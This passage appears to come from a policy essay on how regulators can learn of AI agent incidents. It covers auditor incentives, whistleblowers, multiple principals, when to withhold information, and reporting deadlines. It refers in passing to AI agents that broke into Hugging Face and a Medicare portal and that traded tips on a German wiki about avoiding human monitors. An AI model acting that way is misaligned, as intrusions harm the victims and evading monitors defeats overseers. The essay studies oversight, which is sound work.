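No single party could have given a full account of the July 2026 attack. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July without knowing whose AI agents were responsible. OpenAI had the records that could show this, and four days later it identified the agents as its own. In August, investigators from METR and Redwood Research reported on how the agents had behaved and worked together.

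A principal that relied only on OpenAI would therefore have heard nothing until 20 July at the earliest. Hugging Face's alarm also seems to have helped a victim that hadn't noticed anything, since OpenAI's later review found the Medicare break-in.

Hugging Face could have kept quiet. A company that discloses a break-in tells its customers its security failed, and most of the benefit may go to other victims. Affected parties therefore have some of the same reasons for silence as operators. A regulator could make reporting less damaging to them by accepting confidential reports and by not fining victims for weaknesses they reveal in their reports. It would have to make an exception for victims that were reckless with other people's data.

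### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

Regulators often get a second account of a firm's conduct from an outside auditor. The firm usually chooses and pays the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to please it. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, measured the effect of this incentive in a two-year experiment in Gujarat, India.

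Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Plants in the study that disclosed their audit fee paid about 24,000 rupees on average. A proper audit of a textile plant, by far the most common type in the sample, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so it seems many auditors were skipping some measurements.

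The study covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose about half of them at random for a new system, which made four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about US\$900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, typically 10 days after the auditor's visit.
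- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in boiler smoke, but back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the false readings were just below the limit, where they looked plausible. Auditors reported 73% of plants as being between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, while back-checks found 19% in that range.

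Across all pollutants, 29% of readings falsely showed that a plant complied. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. A few audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported higher pollution under the new one, so better auditors can't explain the result.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants accounted for most of the reduction, which makes sense because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for them. The share of readings within the limits rose by less than three percentage points, too little to distinguish from chance. The average reduction also depends partly on a few control plants with extremely high readings. If those readings are capped, the reduction falls to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

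The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so it can't show which mattered most. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when accuracy pay began, which suggests that the pay had its own effect, but the researchers had not randomised its timing. They think the changes reinforce one another. For example, back-checks give an auditor only a weak incentive to report accurately if plants can still choose whom to rehire, because a reputation for leniency stays valuable.

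The new system did not reduce the share of plants that filed no audit, which was about 30% in both groups. The regulator was still convinced enough to require random assignment in 2015, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, an account by J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong.

### Auditors and evaluators of AI agents

A clean report from an auditor whom the operator chose and paid is weak evidence. In the Gujarat control group, the back-checks imply that about a third of "compliant" readings came from plants over the limit, compared with about 8% under the new system. Both figures assume that auditors never made a compliant plant look dirty. Nobody knows the equivalent figures for AI companies, but an auditor who wants repeat business faces the same temptation.

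A regulator could copy most of the package by assigning auditors from an approved list, paying them from a levy on operators, and having a second team read a random share of the same runs. Back-checks should work better on logs than on chimneys, because a protected log can't change between checks, whereas pollution can change in 10 days. But two readers may disagree over whether an AI agent exceeded its instructions, while two competent engineers should roughly agree about the dust in a smoke sample.

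There may also be too few auditors. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second. If only three groups can evaluate the most capable AI agents, each operator knows it will get one of the three, and each group knows it will keep dealing with the same operators. Random assignment then offers less protection, and principals have to rely more on back-checks.

The regulator must also be willing to act on what it learns. In the year before the Gujarat experiment, the regulator there had cut off water or electricity to about 10% of the plants at least once. More honest audits would probably have changed little if plants had expected no consequences.

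Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a company with continuing access to its systems. The METR and Redwood researchers, by contrast, spent six days at OpenAI after the attack. Evaluators who had been there since the spring could have read the June runs that same month, which might have shortened both the detection lag and the disclosure lag. They would have needed permission to search widely and the right to contact the principal directly.

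After a year in the same office, however, an evaluator may start to see things as the company does. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when they are deeply involved in a client's interests. Gujarat's old rules barred audit firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, but auditors still falsified readings, so rotation alone isn't enough. An operator that can choose and pay its embedded evaluators has much the same influence over them as a Gujarat plant had over its auditor, and if it can also edit their reports, it can block findings too.

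### Employees

Employees can reveal incidents that no victim has noticed. In the section on penalties, a 1% chance of outside discovery limited the charge for a voluntary report to \$150,000. If there is also a 10% chance that an employee tells the regulator, the limit rises to about \$1.6 million. The operator then has a much stronger reason to report first, even if most employees stay loyal.

Whistleblowers can't shorten the detection lag much, because they can only pass on what someone in the company knows. In the Medicare case, they might have shortened the 29-day disclosure lag, but probably not the 54 days before it.

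An employee who speaks up can lose their job, shares in the company and future work in a small industry. Suppose an engineer's losses would total \$2 million. A reward of 10% of a \$15 million fine is \$1.5 million, which wouldn't cover them. Legal protection that halved the losses would make the reward sufficient. The protection shouldn't depend on the operator having broken the law, because an incident may matter to a principal without being illegal, and an engineer can't be expected to know which incidents are illegal.

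Rewards and protection have side effects. If the reward grows with the fine, an employee may delay reporting a small incident until it becomes a large one. An operator may also tell fewer of its staff about incidents, which makes the incidents harder to fix. A duty to report concerns internally would help with that, as long as employees can go to the regulator if nothing happens within a few days.

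### Reports from other parties' AI agents

Chan and colleagues also list incident reporting as a function of shared infrastructure, and include AI agents among those who could report other AI agents. For example, if a customer's AI agent suddenly asked an online shop's AI agent for an administrator's password, the shop's agent could send the regulator a copy of the exchange, along with any identifier, within seconds.

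Because these reports would be quick and easy to make, false alarms are a serious problem. Suppose one exchange in 1,000 involves an incident, and the shop's AI agent reports 95% of those and 1% of the harmless ones. Only about 9% of its reports would then be correct. If a second AI agent with the same accuracy independently reports the same visitor, the chance of a real incident rises to 90%. A regulator could therefore leave single reports in a database and investigate when several parties report the same AI agent.

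That calculation holds only if the two AI agents make independent mistakes. If both run on the same model, they may misread a harmless request in the same way, and the second report adds little. Two AI agents might also keep quiet about each other, as OpenAI's agents did on the German wiki when they traded tips on avoiding human monitors. A regulator should give more weight to reports from different developers' models and from parties with opposing interests.

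### When every principal leaves it to the others

OpenAI's AI agents reached websites in several countries in 2026, so several governments wanted to know what had happened. Economists call it common agency when several principals deal with one agent. One principal's inspection can inform all the others, so each is tempted to wait for another to inspect, and having more principals may not lead to more inspections.

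Let $n$ principals each gain $V$ if at least one of them inspects the operator. An inspection costs $c$, which is less than $V$, and whoever inspects pays for it. The principals decide separately and all behave alike, so each of them waits with the same probability $x$. One that inspects gets $V-c$. One that waits gets $V$ unless the other $n-1$ wait too. In equilibrium the two options must be equally good:

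$$V-c = V(1-x^{n-1})$$

This gives $x^{n-1} = c/V$, so the chance that nobody inspects is

$$x^n = \left(\frac{c}{V}\right)^{n/(n-1)}$$

With an inspection at \$200,000 that is worth \$500,000 to each principal, $c/V$ is 0.4:

| Principals | Chance that a given principal inspects | Chance that nobody inspects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 60% | 16% |
| 5 | 20% | 32% |
| 20 | 5% | 38% |

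A single principal would always inspect, but five principals who together value the inspection at \$2.5 million go without one about a third of the time. Each can expect to gain only \$300,000, the same as if it paid for every inspection itself. If the five split the bill, each would gain \$460,000. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann named this problem the volunteer's dilemma.

Employees face the same dilemma. If ten engineers know about an incident, and speaking up would harm each of them 40% as much as disclosure would benefit them, the chance that all ten stay silent is 36%, compared with 16% if only two engineers know. Legal protection that reduces the harm to 10% of the benefit lowers the chance for ten engineers to 8%.

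The obvious remedy is to make one principal the inspector and have the others contribute. This works within a country, where a legislature can assign the job. Between countries, this arrangement requires a treaty, or at least trust that the inspecting government will share what it finds.

### Too little monitoring, or too much

Gailmard (2009), in *Multiple Principals and Oversight of Bureaucratic Policy-Making*, shows that oversight can be too weak even when principals want the same thing. In his model, two legislative committees can each pay to audit an agency that knows more than they do about a project's cost. An audit reveals the truth only some of the time, and both committees see the result. For some audit costs, the committees conduct fewer audits than would be best for them jointly.

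Better audits can also leave the committees worse off. In a simplified example with invented figures, an audit costs \$200,000, and discovering an incident is worth \$1 million to each of two regulators, who decide one after the other. If an audit finds 70% of incidents, a second audit raises the chance of discovery from 70% to 91%. That increase is worth \$210,000 to the regulator who pays for it, which is more than the audit costs, so both regulators audit. If audits improve and find 75%, a second one adds only about 19 percentage points, worth about \$190,000, which is less than it costs. Only one regulator then audits, and the chance of discovery falls from 91% to 75%. After costs, the two regulators together are \$120,000 worse off.

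Gailmard also allows for benefits that go only to the principal who investigates, such as the publicity a senator gets for exposing waste. Such benefits counteract free-riding, although they presumably favour investigations that make good headlines. A minister would probably rather investigate a break-in at a health agency than a slow rise in minor errors.

Principals can also monitor too much. Khalil, Martimort and Parigi (2005), in *Monitoring a Common Agent*, study several principals, such as a firm's financiers, who want income from the same agent and write their contracts separately. If they can coordinate their monitoring or verify each other's, they monitor excessively, and their contracts resemble shares, with payments that depend on what the agent earns. If they can't, each relies on the others to monitor, so they monitor very little and settle for flat payments that resemble debt.

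Regulators of AI agents could face either problem. If their inspections are secret, each may assume that another is watching. The equivalent of a flat payment would then be a standard charge per incident, whatever happened, because nobody had checked. If their inspections are visible, each may want its own. One copy of the evidence about the Hugging Face attack could have served all fifteen American states that wanted it preserved. But separate demands for interviews and documents would take up staff an operator needs to search its logs.

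### One strict government can undo the others' leniency

Several principals can also make it harder to reward disclosure. Suppose three governments would each fine an operator \$15 million for hiding an incident, and there is a 20% chance that it comes to light and all three learn of it. Silence then costs the operator \$9 million on average. If each government charges the operator \$3 million when it reports voluntarily, reporting also costs \$9 million, so a slightly lower charge would persuade the operator to report.

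If one of the three governments refuses to give a discount, reporting costs the operator \$21 million, because a report to any government soon reaches the others. The operator therefore stays silent. It would stay silent even if the other two governments waived their fines entirely, because reporting would still cost \$15 million.

The governments could agree not to pass reports on, but then the third government would not learn of the problem, which might be a security hole in its own servers. It would be better for them all to promise that a prompt report to one government counts as a report to all. The strict government might accept this because otherwise the operator would tell nobody.

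### Credit for reports that prove right

Informants who share reports may still distort them. *Compliance Moral Hazard and the Backfiring Mandate* (Ni, Zheng and Birge, 2026) studies banks that each see part of a money-laundering network. The banks would catch more launderers by pooling their suspicions. But a bank that flags a customer may bring investigations on itself and reveal information to competitors, while all the banks share the benefit. Each bank is therefore tempted to understate its suspicions. The parties that each see part of an AI agent's activity, such as its operator, a cloud company and the websites it visits, could face the same temptation.

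Under the proposed remedy, each bank regularly states the probability that a transaction is illicit. When the truth comes out at time $T$, a coordinator credits the bank for each of its earlier statements:

$$\text{credit} = \sum_{t<T} \gamma^{T-t}\, C \left[1-(\hat y_t - y)^2\right]$$

Here $\hat y_t$ is the bank's stated probability at time $t$ that the transaction was illicit, $y$ is 1 if it was and 0 if not, $C$ is the value at stake, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below one. The part in square brackets is the scoring rule from the section on records. Credits can be cash, reductions in later penalties, or better access to shared intelligence.

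A bank that is 90% sure but states 10% gives up an expected 64% of the maximum credit in each period until it states its true belief, so the rule rewards early warnings. The discount factor slightly weakens this reward because the oldest statements count least. The coordinator must also score transactions that turn out to be clean. The paper introduces the credit for transactions confirmed as illicit, but if only those counted, a bank would do best by stating 100% for everything.

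The incentive to report honestly is weak when the distortion is small. In one of the paper's examples, a bank has three transactions with true probabilities of 60%, 70% and 80%. Honest statements earn an expected 2.39 units of credit, and statements a fifth too low earn 2.33, only 2.5% less. (The paper prints 2.357, which understates the loss.) Ni and colleagues show that this difference can be enough to keep banks honest if investigations depend on the pooled reports of many banks, because one bank's understatement then hardly reduces its own costs. That is plausible with hundreds of banks, but if the pool were five large AI companies, each would noticeably affect the result and have more reason to understate.

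Another assumption, that the chance of the truth coming out does not depend on the bank's own report, fits AI agents even less well. Police or auditors may uncover money laundering without the bank's help, but the Medicare break-in came to light through OpenAI's own email. If an operator's silence keeps the truth from coming out, the coordinator never scores that silence, so the credits work best for incidents that leave traces with several parties.

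In the paper's simulations, welfare reaches 54% of the ideal if the banks share nothing, 56% if a mandate makes them share, and 87% with credits. The mandate therefore raises welfare by only two percentage points. According to the introduction, sharing without incentives can be worse than no sharing, mainly when competition is very strong. The introduction describes this result for voluntary sharing, but the abstract describes it for mandates.

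The paper uses an IBM dataset of 1.4 million synthetic transactions over 10 days in seven markets, so these figures don't show how real banks behave, let alone AI companies. To test detection, Ni and colleagues made the dishonest banks understate by scaling down their models by a fifth. No bank chose to understate, and the test doesn't show that credits would have prevented it.

In the detection test, pooling also increases false alarms. With honest sharing, the banks miss 10% of illicit transactions instead of 22%, but they wrongly flag 5.7% of clean ones instead of 2.8%. If 1% of transactions are illicit, sharing catches about 12 more illicit ones per 10,000 transactions and wrongly flags about 290 more clean ones. That may be acceptable if a clerk can clear a false alarm in two minutes, but probably not if a false alarm means shutting down an AI agent that a hospital depends on.

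Ni and colleagues also consider whom to recruit. If a group's value comes from the links between its members, each firm's contribution depends on how much it deals with the others, not on its size as such. By that reasoning, a regulator should first recruit services that many operators' AI agents visit, such as code hosts and web archives. A large operator whose agents rarely leave its own network would add much less.

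## The case for a principal who is not told everything

A principal may do better if it knows less, or learns things later, when it can't write a contract on everything it sees and then keep to it. Real principals often can't do this. A customer can't list every possible excuse in a contract, and a government can change its mind after an incident. In the earlier sections, more information always helped the principal, and the only questions were how to get it and who should pay. Holmström's informativeness principle supports that view, but it assumes a principal that can write and keep such a contract.

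### Excuses

A customer might warn an operator that it will end their contract after any incident. The operator will believe this only if it expects the customer to still want to end the contract when an incident happens. Crémer's *Arm's Length Relationships* (1995) showed that making information about an agent's performance easier to get can make such threats less credible and so weaken the agent's incentives.

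Suppose losing a contract would cost an operator \$1 million, and taking care costs \$150,000 and lowers the chance of an incident from 30% to 10%. A customer that sees only that an incident happened will switch operators, because it expects a new one to be better on average. Taking care therefore saves the operator an expected 20% of \$1 million, or \$200,000, so it takes care. Now suppose the customer can also find out why each incident happened. It learns that half of the operators with incidents are good ones that had bad luck, and it keeps those. An operator that doesn't know which half it would be in now expects to save only \$100,000 by taking care, which is less than the \$150,000 it would spend, so it stops.

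An informed customer also gains something, because it no longer drops good operators. Ignorance is better only if this gain is smaller than the loss in the operator's care, and only if the customer cannot commit to a penalty in advance. A law that fixed a fine for every incident, with no excuses allowed, would keep the operator careful however much the regulator knew. A regulator that can set the fine afterwards is closer to Crémer's principal, who cannot make that commitment.

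Information can make a principal too harsh as well as too soft. In a model by Zhu (2019), the principal monitors the agent privately, and its own unverifiable reports determine the agent's pay and dismissal. Some kinds of extra information would let the principal extract a lot of effort, but with a large loss of efficiency, so it would rather commit in advance not to do so. Crémer (2009), in *Arm's length relationships without moral hazard*, applies the idea to disclosure and shows that cutting the flow of information between the two sides can strengthen the agent's incentive to reveal what it knows.

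### Decisions made for show

Prat (2005), in *The Wrong Kind of Transparency*, distinguishes between seeing what an agent did and seeing the result. The numbers in his abstract example also fit an operator's reviewers, who label each suspicious run an incident or harmless. Half of these runs are incidents. Half of the reviewers are good, meaning they recognise every incident but can only guess about harmless runs. The others guess every time. No reviewer knows which kind he is, and each wants the principal to think he is good.

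Reviewers who say what they think are right 62.5% of the time. Suppose the principal sees each call, later learns the truth, and assumes that reviewers are saying what they think. It will then put the chance that a reviewer is good at:

| The reviewer's call | The run was an incident | The run was harmless |
|---|---|---|
| "Incident" | 67% | 50% |
| "Harmless" | 0% | 50% |

Calling a run an incident never makes a reviewer look worse and sometimes makes him look better. A reviewer who thinks a run is harmless has a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The principal's estimate of the chance that he is a good reviewer will average 33% if he says "harmless" and 56% if he says "incident". He therefore says "incident", and so does every other reviewer. The calls are then right only half the time, and the principal learns nothing about which reviewers are good.

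If the principal sees only whether a call was right, a right call raises its estimate to 60% and a wrong one lowers it to 33%. (Prat prints 40% for a wrong call, but the estimates must average the original 50%.) A reviewer now looks best by being right as often as possible, so he says what he thinks.

Seeing the calls isn't always harmful. Let $F$ be the share of harmless runs that a reviewer calls incidents and $C$ the share of incidents he catches, with $g$ for good reviewers, $b$ for bad ones, and bars for the average over both. When incidents and harmless runs are equally common, and "incident" is the more flattering call, the reviewers stay honest under observation if

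$$\frac{F_b - F_g}{C_g - C_b} \ge \frac{\bar F}{\bar C}$$

In the example, the left side is zero because good reviewers raise as many false alarms as bad ones. If good reviewers flagged no more than a quarter of harmless runs as incidents, the condition would hold, and the principal could watch every call and learn more about its reviewers with no downside. The problem arises when good reviewers differ from bad ones mainly in one kind of answer. If they stood out by clearing harmless runs, all reviewers could instead be pushed to clear every run, which a regulator should fear more.

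Prat also finds that a principal can watch decisions more safely the more likely it is to learn how they turned out, because only the fear of failure stops people from conforming. Decisions should therefore not become visible before their results. His evidence is suggestive at best. In one comparison, American pension funds, whose investors discuss strategy with the managers, did worse than mutual funds, whose investors mostly look at yearly returns, but the two kinds of fund also differ in other ways.

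### Being overruled

A principal that knows a lot can also discourage an agent from finding things out. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) describes a principal and an agent who both look for a good project, with the principal having the final say. The principal overrules the agent if it has found the project it likes best, and otherwise accepts the agent's proposal.

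Suppose a hospital wants an operator's AI agent to handle its billing, and there are many ways to set this up. Let $E$ be the chance that the hospital knows which plan it prefers, $e$ the chance that the operator finds its own favourite, and $b$ what the operator gains if that plan goes ahead. The operator searches until the marginal cost of searching, $g'(e)$, equals its marginal benefit:

$$g'(e) = (1-E)\,b$$

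The more the hospital knows, the less the operator gains from searching. The table assumes that the operator finds a plan 90% of the time if the hospital never overrules it, and that it searches less in proportion to the chance of being overruled. It also assumes that the operator's favourite plan is worth 90% as much to the hospital as the hospital's own favourite, and that the hospital gets its information for free.

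| Chance that the hospital is informed | Chance that the operator finds a plan | Hospital's average result, as a share of its best plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 81% |
| 50% | 45% | 70% |
| 80% | 18% | 83% |

A half-informed hospital does worse than an uninformed one, and it has to be informed roughly 77% of the time to do as well. But this depends on the hospital and the operator wanting nearly the same thing. If the hospital valued the operator's plan only half as much as its own, becoming half informed would raise its average result from 45% to 61%.

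The operator may also hide what it already knows. Aghion and Tirole show that an agent under the principal's authority helps inform the principal only if it expects to gain more from the principal's choice than from the chance of getting its own way. In the middle row, the operator keeps quiet unless the hospital's favourite plan would give it at least 45% of what the operator's own favourite would.

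### News in batches

Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991), in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*, study partners who see only imperfect evidence of each other's efforts. They find that faster reports make cooperation harder when the partners are already patient.

A simplified version with invented figures shows why. An operator could save \$10,000 a month by being careless. The monthly evidence looks bad 10% of the time if the operator is careful and 20% of the time if it is careless. The customer can respond to bad evidence by suspending the work, which hurts the operator and gains the customer nothing. If the customer decides every month whether to suspend, a suspension must cost the operator \$100,000 to deter carelessness, so a careful operator loses an average of \$10,000 a month to suspensions caused by bad luck.

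Now suppose the evidence arrives every two months, and the customer suspends the work only if both months look bad. Carelessness in one month raises the chance of suspension from 1% to 2%, so the suspension has to cost the operator \$1 million to deter it. A careful operator is suspended only 1% of the time, which costs it \$10,000 every two months on average, half as much as before. The delay is essential because an operator that learned the first month had looked good would know it was safe and could be careless in the second.

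Longer batches save more but need bigger threats. A three-month batch requires the threat of a suspension that costs \$10 million, which may be more than the whole relationship is worth.

The principal can see the agent's results immediately and still withhold them from the agent. *Contracting with Repeated Moral Hazard and Private Evaluations* (Fuchs, 2005) models a case where only the principal sees these results. In this model, the principal loses nothing by paying a constant wage and giving no feedback until it dismisses the agent.

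### Not seeing, seeing late, and not acting

These arguments rarely require the principal to stay ignorant, so they are not a general case for secrecy. Even Crémer's customer could read every excuse if it had bound itself to ignore them. Prat's principal can look at the reviewers' calls once the results are in. The hospital could know everything if the operator trusted it not to interfere. Fuchs's principal sees every result immediately and keeps it to itself.

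A principal who promises not to act gives up no information, but others may not believe the promise. Prat points out that the principal gains most from looking afterwards in exactly the cases where it should have promised not to look. Ignorance is more convincing because a principal can't act on what it doesn't know. Aghion and Tirole suggest that a principal who deals with many agents could build a reputation for overruling them only on important matters. It could also let an agent start without approval and keep the right to stop the work, but only at a large loss to itself. It would then use that right only when the stakes were large.

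Governments can also divide information between offices, as American aviation does with NASA and the FAA. One office could receive incident reports immediately and help fix the problem, while another decides on penalties and sees only what the law allows. Limits on the second office would then not delay the fix.

A principal can also know something without publishing it. *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* (Jain and Roy, 2026) describes a company headquarters that asks a regional manager how much capacity to build. The manager always wants more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong, so good news about demand makes her advice less credible. In the main example, a fully public forecast lets her convey five distinctions about local conditions after bad news and none after good news. A vaguer forecast allows four after one report and two after the other.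 If headquarters keeps the raw data and publishes only the vaguer forecast, it gets better advice and still knows demand just as precisely. A regulator could likewise withhold a risk forecast that would give operators a reason to distort their answers.

### Overload, leaks and trade secrets

One drawback of full information, unrelated to incentives, is that somebody has to read it. Suppose a regulator's staff can read 40 reports a day and 50 arrive. After 60 days, 600 reports are unread, and a new one waits 15 days if the staff read them in order. If an extra reporting duty caused this backlog, it has lengthened the uptake lag by more than most deadlines could shorten the disclosure lag.

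Penalties for silence make this worse because an operator in doubt will report. The conformity in Prat's example has the same effect. Reviewers who say what they think flag 62.5% of runs, whereas observed reviewers flag all of them. Observed reviewers therefore miss no incidents, but the principal can't use their flags to decide which runs to examine.

Aghion and Tirole argue that overload can be useful because a manager with too many subordinates can't check each one, so the subordinates show more initiative. In their model, the best-run firm is always somewhat overloaded. A manager with fewer subordinates who promised to spend the spare time on leisure instead of checking wouldn't be believed. Overload may suit a customer choosing between billing plans, but for a regulator, an unread report may mean that a server stays open to attackers.

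Leaks are a more serious risk. Anyone who reads a report describing an unrepaired security hole could learn how to exploit it. If each recipient has a 1% chance of leaking the report, independently of the others, sending it to 30 offices instead of three raises the chance of a leak from 3% to 26%. Prat mentions a similar worry in finance, where competitors could copy a fund's investments if they saw them in real time. A proposed American rule therefore allowed funds to delay disclosure, usually by 60 days. Similarly, the details of a security hole could be shared only with the people who can repair it until they have done so.

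Full logs may contain what users typed and how the operator built its system. A principal that only wants to motivate care may not need any of that. *Information Design in the Principal-Agent Problem* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2022) shows that a well-designed signal with two values is enough to get an agent to take any action that creates at least as much total value as the cheapest one, as long as that value isn't negative. Suppose care costs an operator \$5 million and carelessness \$2 million, and the customer pays \$10 million for a certificate. If careful operators always get the certificate and careless ones get it at most 70% of the time, the operator has no reason to be careless. An auditor could read the logs and pass on only the result. The customer would have to trust the auditor, though, and couldn't learn from the certificate which server to repair.

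### When outsiders are still being harmed

The strongest reply is that these models describe problems of effort and judgement, where the gains and losses fall on the parties to the relationship. Aghion and Tirole themselves exclude cases where both sides know in advance what counts as wrong, such as embezzlement or cheating on taxes, and say that more checking always makes the agent behave better in those cases. Breaking into a government server is the same kind of case.

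The batching example also left out the harm that delay can cause. Two-month batches hold back the first month's news by about 30 days. If one month in 100 contains an incident that is still harming someone, and the harm exceeds about \$33,000 a day, the delay costs more than the \$5,000 a month that batching saves. Since outsiders bear that harm, the customer and the operator might still prefer batches. The solution is to report incidents as they occur and batch only the evidence about ordinary performance.

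| Oversight task | What the principal should see |
|---|---|
| Closing a hole in someone's system | The affected system and the method, at once |
| Stopping an AI agent that is exceeding its authority | What it is doing, at once |
| Checking that logs are complete | As much as inspectors can afford to check |
| Assessing an operator's reviewers | Results first, individual decisions later |
| Choosing how an AI agent does a permitted task | Only what matters enough to overrule |
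| Reviewing ordinary performance | Periodic results, with incidents reported separately |

A single incident can involve several of these tasks. Services Australia needed to know at once that an AI agent had got into the Medicare portal, and how. It did not urgently need to see OpenAI staff's discussions about why their monitoring had missed the break-in. People who expect a minister to read their messages next week may well write them with the minister in mind. Services Australia can wait to read those discussions until the vulnerability is fixed, as long as OpenAI is required to preserve them.

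## How soon a report should be due, and about what

An operator will often be wrong if it reports an incident on the first day it suspects one, but waiting until it has finished investigating may make the report too late to help anybody. OpenAI, for example, waited at least 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in.

Public-health agencies have long had this problem with outbreaks. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments acted on case counts they knew were incomplete and biased. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, argue that decisions about AI incidents can't wait for perfect data either. That is surely right, but it doesn't settle how many days a regulator should allow, because a day or two of checking can remove a lot of errors.

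### What a day of checking is worth

Suppose each day of ignorance costs $h$, and a false alarm, meaning a notice about an incident that never happened, costs $F$. After $t$ days of checking, the chance of a false alarm is $0.5e^{-0.2t}$. Half of all suspicions are therefore wrong at the start, and each day of checking removes about 18% of the errors that remain. The expected cost of waiting $t$ days is

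$$C(t) = ht + 0.5\,F e^{-0.2t}$$

Waiting is worthwhile until another day of ignorance costs more than another day of checking saves, which happens at

$$t^* = 5\ln\frac{F}{10h}$$

If $F$ is no more than ten times $h$, the operator should report at once. Here are the costs for a false alarm at \$1 million and two invented values of $h$:

| Days before the report | Chance of a false alarm | Total cost at \$20,000 a day | Total cost at \$100,000 a day |
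|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | \$500,000 | \$500,000 |
| 2 | 34% | \$375,000 | \$535,000 |
| 8 | 10% | \$261,000 | \$901,000 |
| 15 | 2% | \$325,000 | \$1,525,000 |
| 29 | 0.2% | \$582,000 | \$2,902,000 |

If ignorance costs \$20,000 a day, the best wait is about eight days. If it costs \$100,000 a day, the best wait is zero, because the first day of checking saves only about \$91,000. A wait of 29 days would be best only if ignorance cost about \$300 a day, or if a false alarm cost \$66 million.

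The best wait also depends on how quickly the operator learns. If checking removed errors only a quarter as fast, the best wait at \$20,000 a day would fall from eight days to four and a half. At a fifth of the speed, it would be zero, because waiting would remove too few errors to justify the delay. An operator that can't easily find out whether its suspicion is right should therefore report it sooner. The Medicare break-in was such a case, since only Services Australia could inspect the server from the inside.

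Operators who can choose when to report will usually wait too long, because a false alarm embarrasses them while other people bear most of the cost of not knowing about an incident. An operator that bears the full \$1 million but only a tenth of the \$20,000 a day would wait almost 20 days. This tendency to delay is the main argument for a legal deadline, but any single deadline will be wrong for many incidents. An eight-day deadline is about right for the cheaper incident in the table but adds \$400,000 to the cost of the more expensive one.

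### A short notice first

An operator can avoid much of the conflict between speed and completeness by reporting twice. A first notice can name the affected system, describe what the AI agent seems to have done, and list what the operator doesn't know yet. The causes and the full extent can wait for a later report.

Suppose a false first notice costs only \$50,000, because the recipient checks a server instead of shutting it down. Suppose also that the notice lets the recipient prevent most of the harm, so each further day without the full report costs \$2,000 instead of \$20,000. The operator should then send the notice at once and the full report after about 20 days. The expected total cost is about \$74,000, compared with \$261,000 for the best single report.

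Sending a first notice at once only works if recipients treat it as provisional. If a false notice costs more than about \$420,000, it is better to wait eight days and report once. A hospital that disconnects its billing system at every warning could easily reach that figure. The operator also needs a deadline for the full report, or it may send three vague lines and consider the matter closed. A regulator shouldn't treat an honest but mistaken notice the same way as the invented reports described in the section on rewards.

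Staged reports are already common in cyber security. The EU's NIS2 Directive, which covers essential services such as energy and hospitals, requires an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report about a month later.

Regulators that count incidents have to allow for late reports. Abraham and colleagues describe how epidemiologists estimate the usual pattern of delays and use it to correct the latest figures. If regulators normally hear about 60% of a month's incidents by the end of the next month, 12 reports by then imply about 20 incidents. In their data on self-driving cars, taken largely from press reports, the average delay was 170 days, so uncorrected counts for recent months would be far too low.

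### When the clock starts

A deadline of 24 hours means little if the operator can decide when the 24 hours begin. Most rules count from when the operator becomes aware of an incident, but awareness can come gradually. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, explains that a flag from its monitor only means somebody should review what the AI agent did. The monitor can flag legitimate activity, so a duty to report every flag would send the regulator too many false alarms. But if the time counts only from the end of a review, an operator can delay the deadline by leaving flags unread.

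One solution is a separate deadline for reviewing serious flags, after which the law treats the operator as aware. Complaints from people, such as a website owner, would have to trigger this deadline just as automated alerts do. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

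Sidhu and colleagues also point out that nobody has settled when one incident ends and another begins. OpenAI's AI agents made around 13,000 edits to the German wiki in a week. If the whole week counts as one incident, a notice about the first edit covers all the later ones, but if each edit counts separately, the operator must file 13,000 reports. A sensible rule would require one notice, then an update whenever the AI agents reach a new system or use a new method.

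### The rules compared

The EU's AI Act has one reporting rule for high-risk systems, in Article 73, and another for the most capable general-purpose models, whose developers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets deadlines in days for meeting this requirement. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover developers of the most advanced models.

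| Rule | What triggers a report | Clock starts | Deadline | Recipient | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | A high-risk system leads to death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | Awareness | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | National market surveillance authorities | Set by each member state |
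| EU code of practice | The same kinds of harm, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | Awareness that the model was involved | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for a breach, 10 for a death, otherwise 15 | The EU's AI Office and national authorities | Under the Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury after theft of a model or loss of control over it, harm from a catastrophic risk, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely | Discovery | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases | \$1 million per violation |
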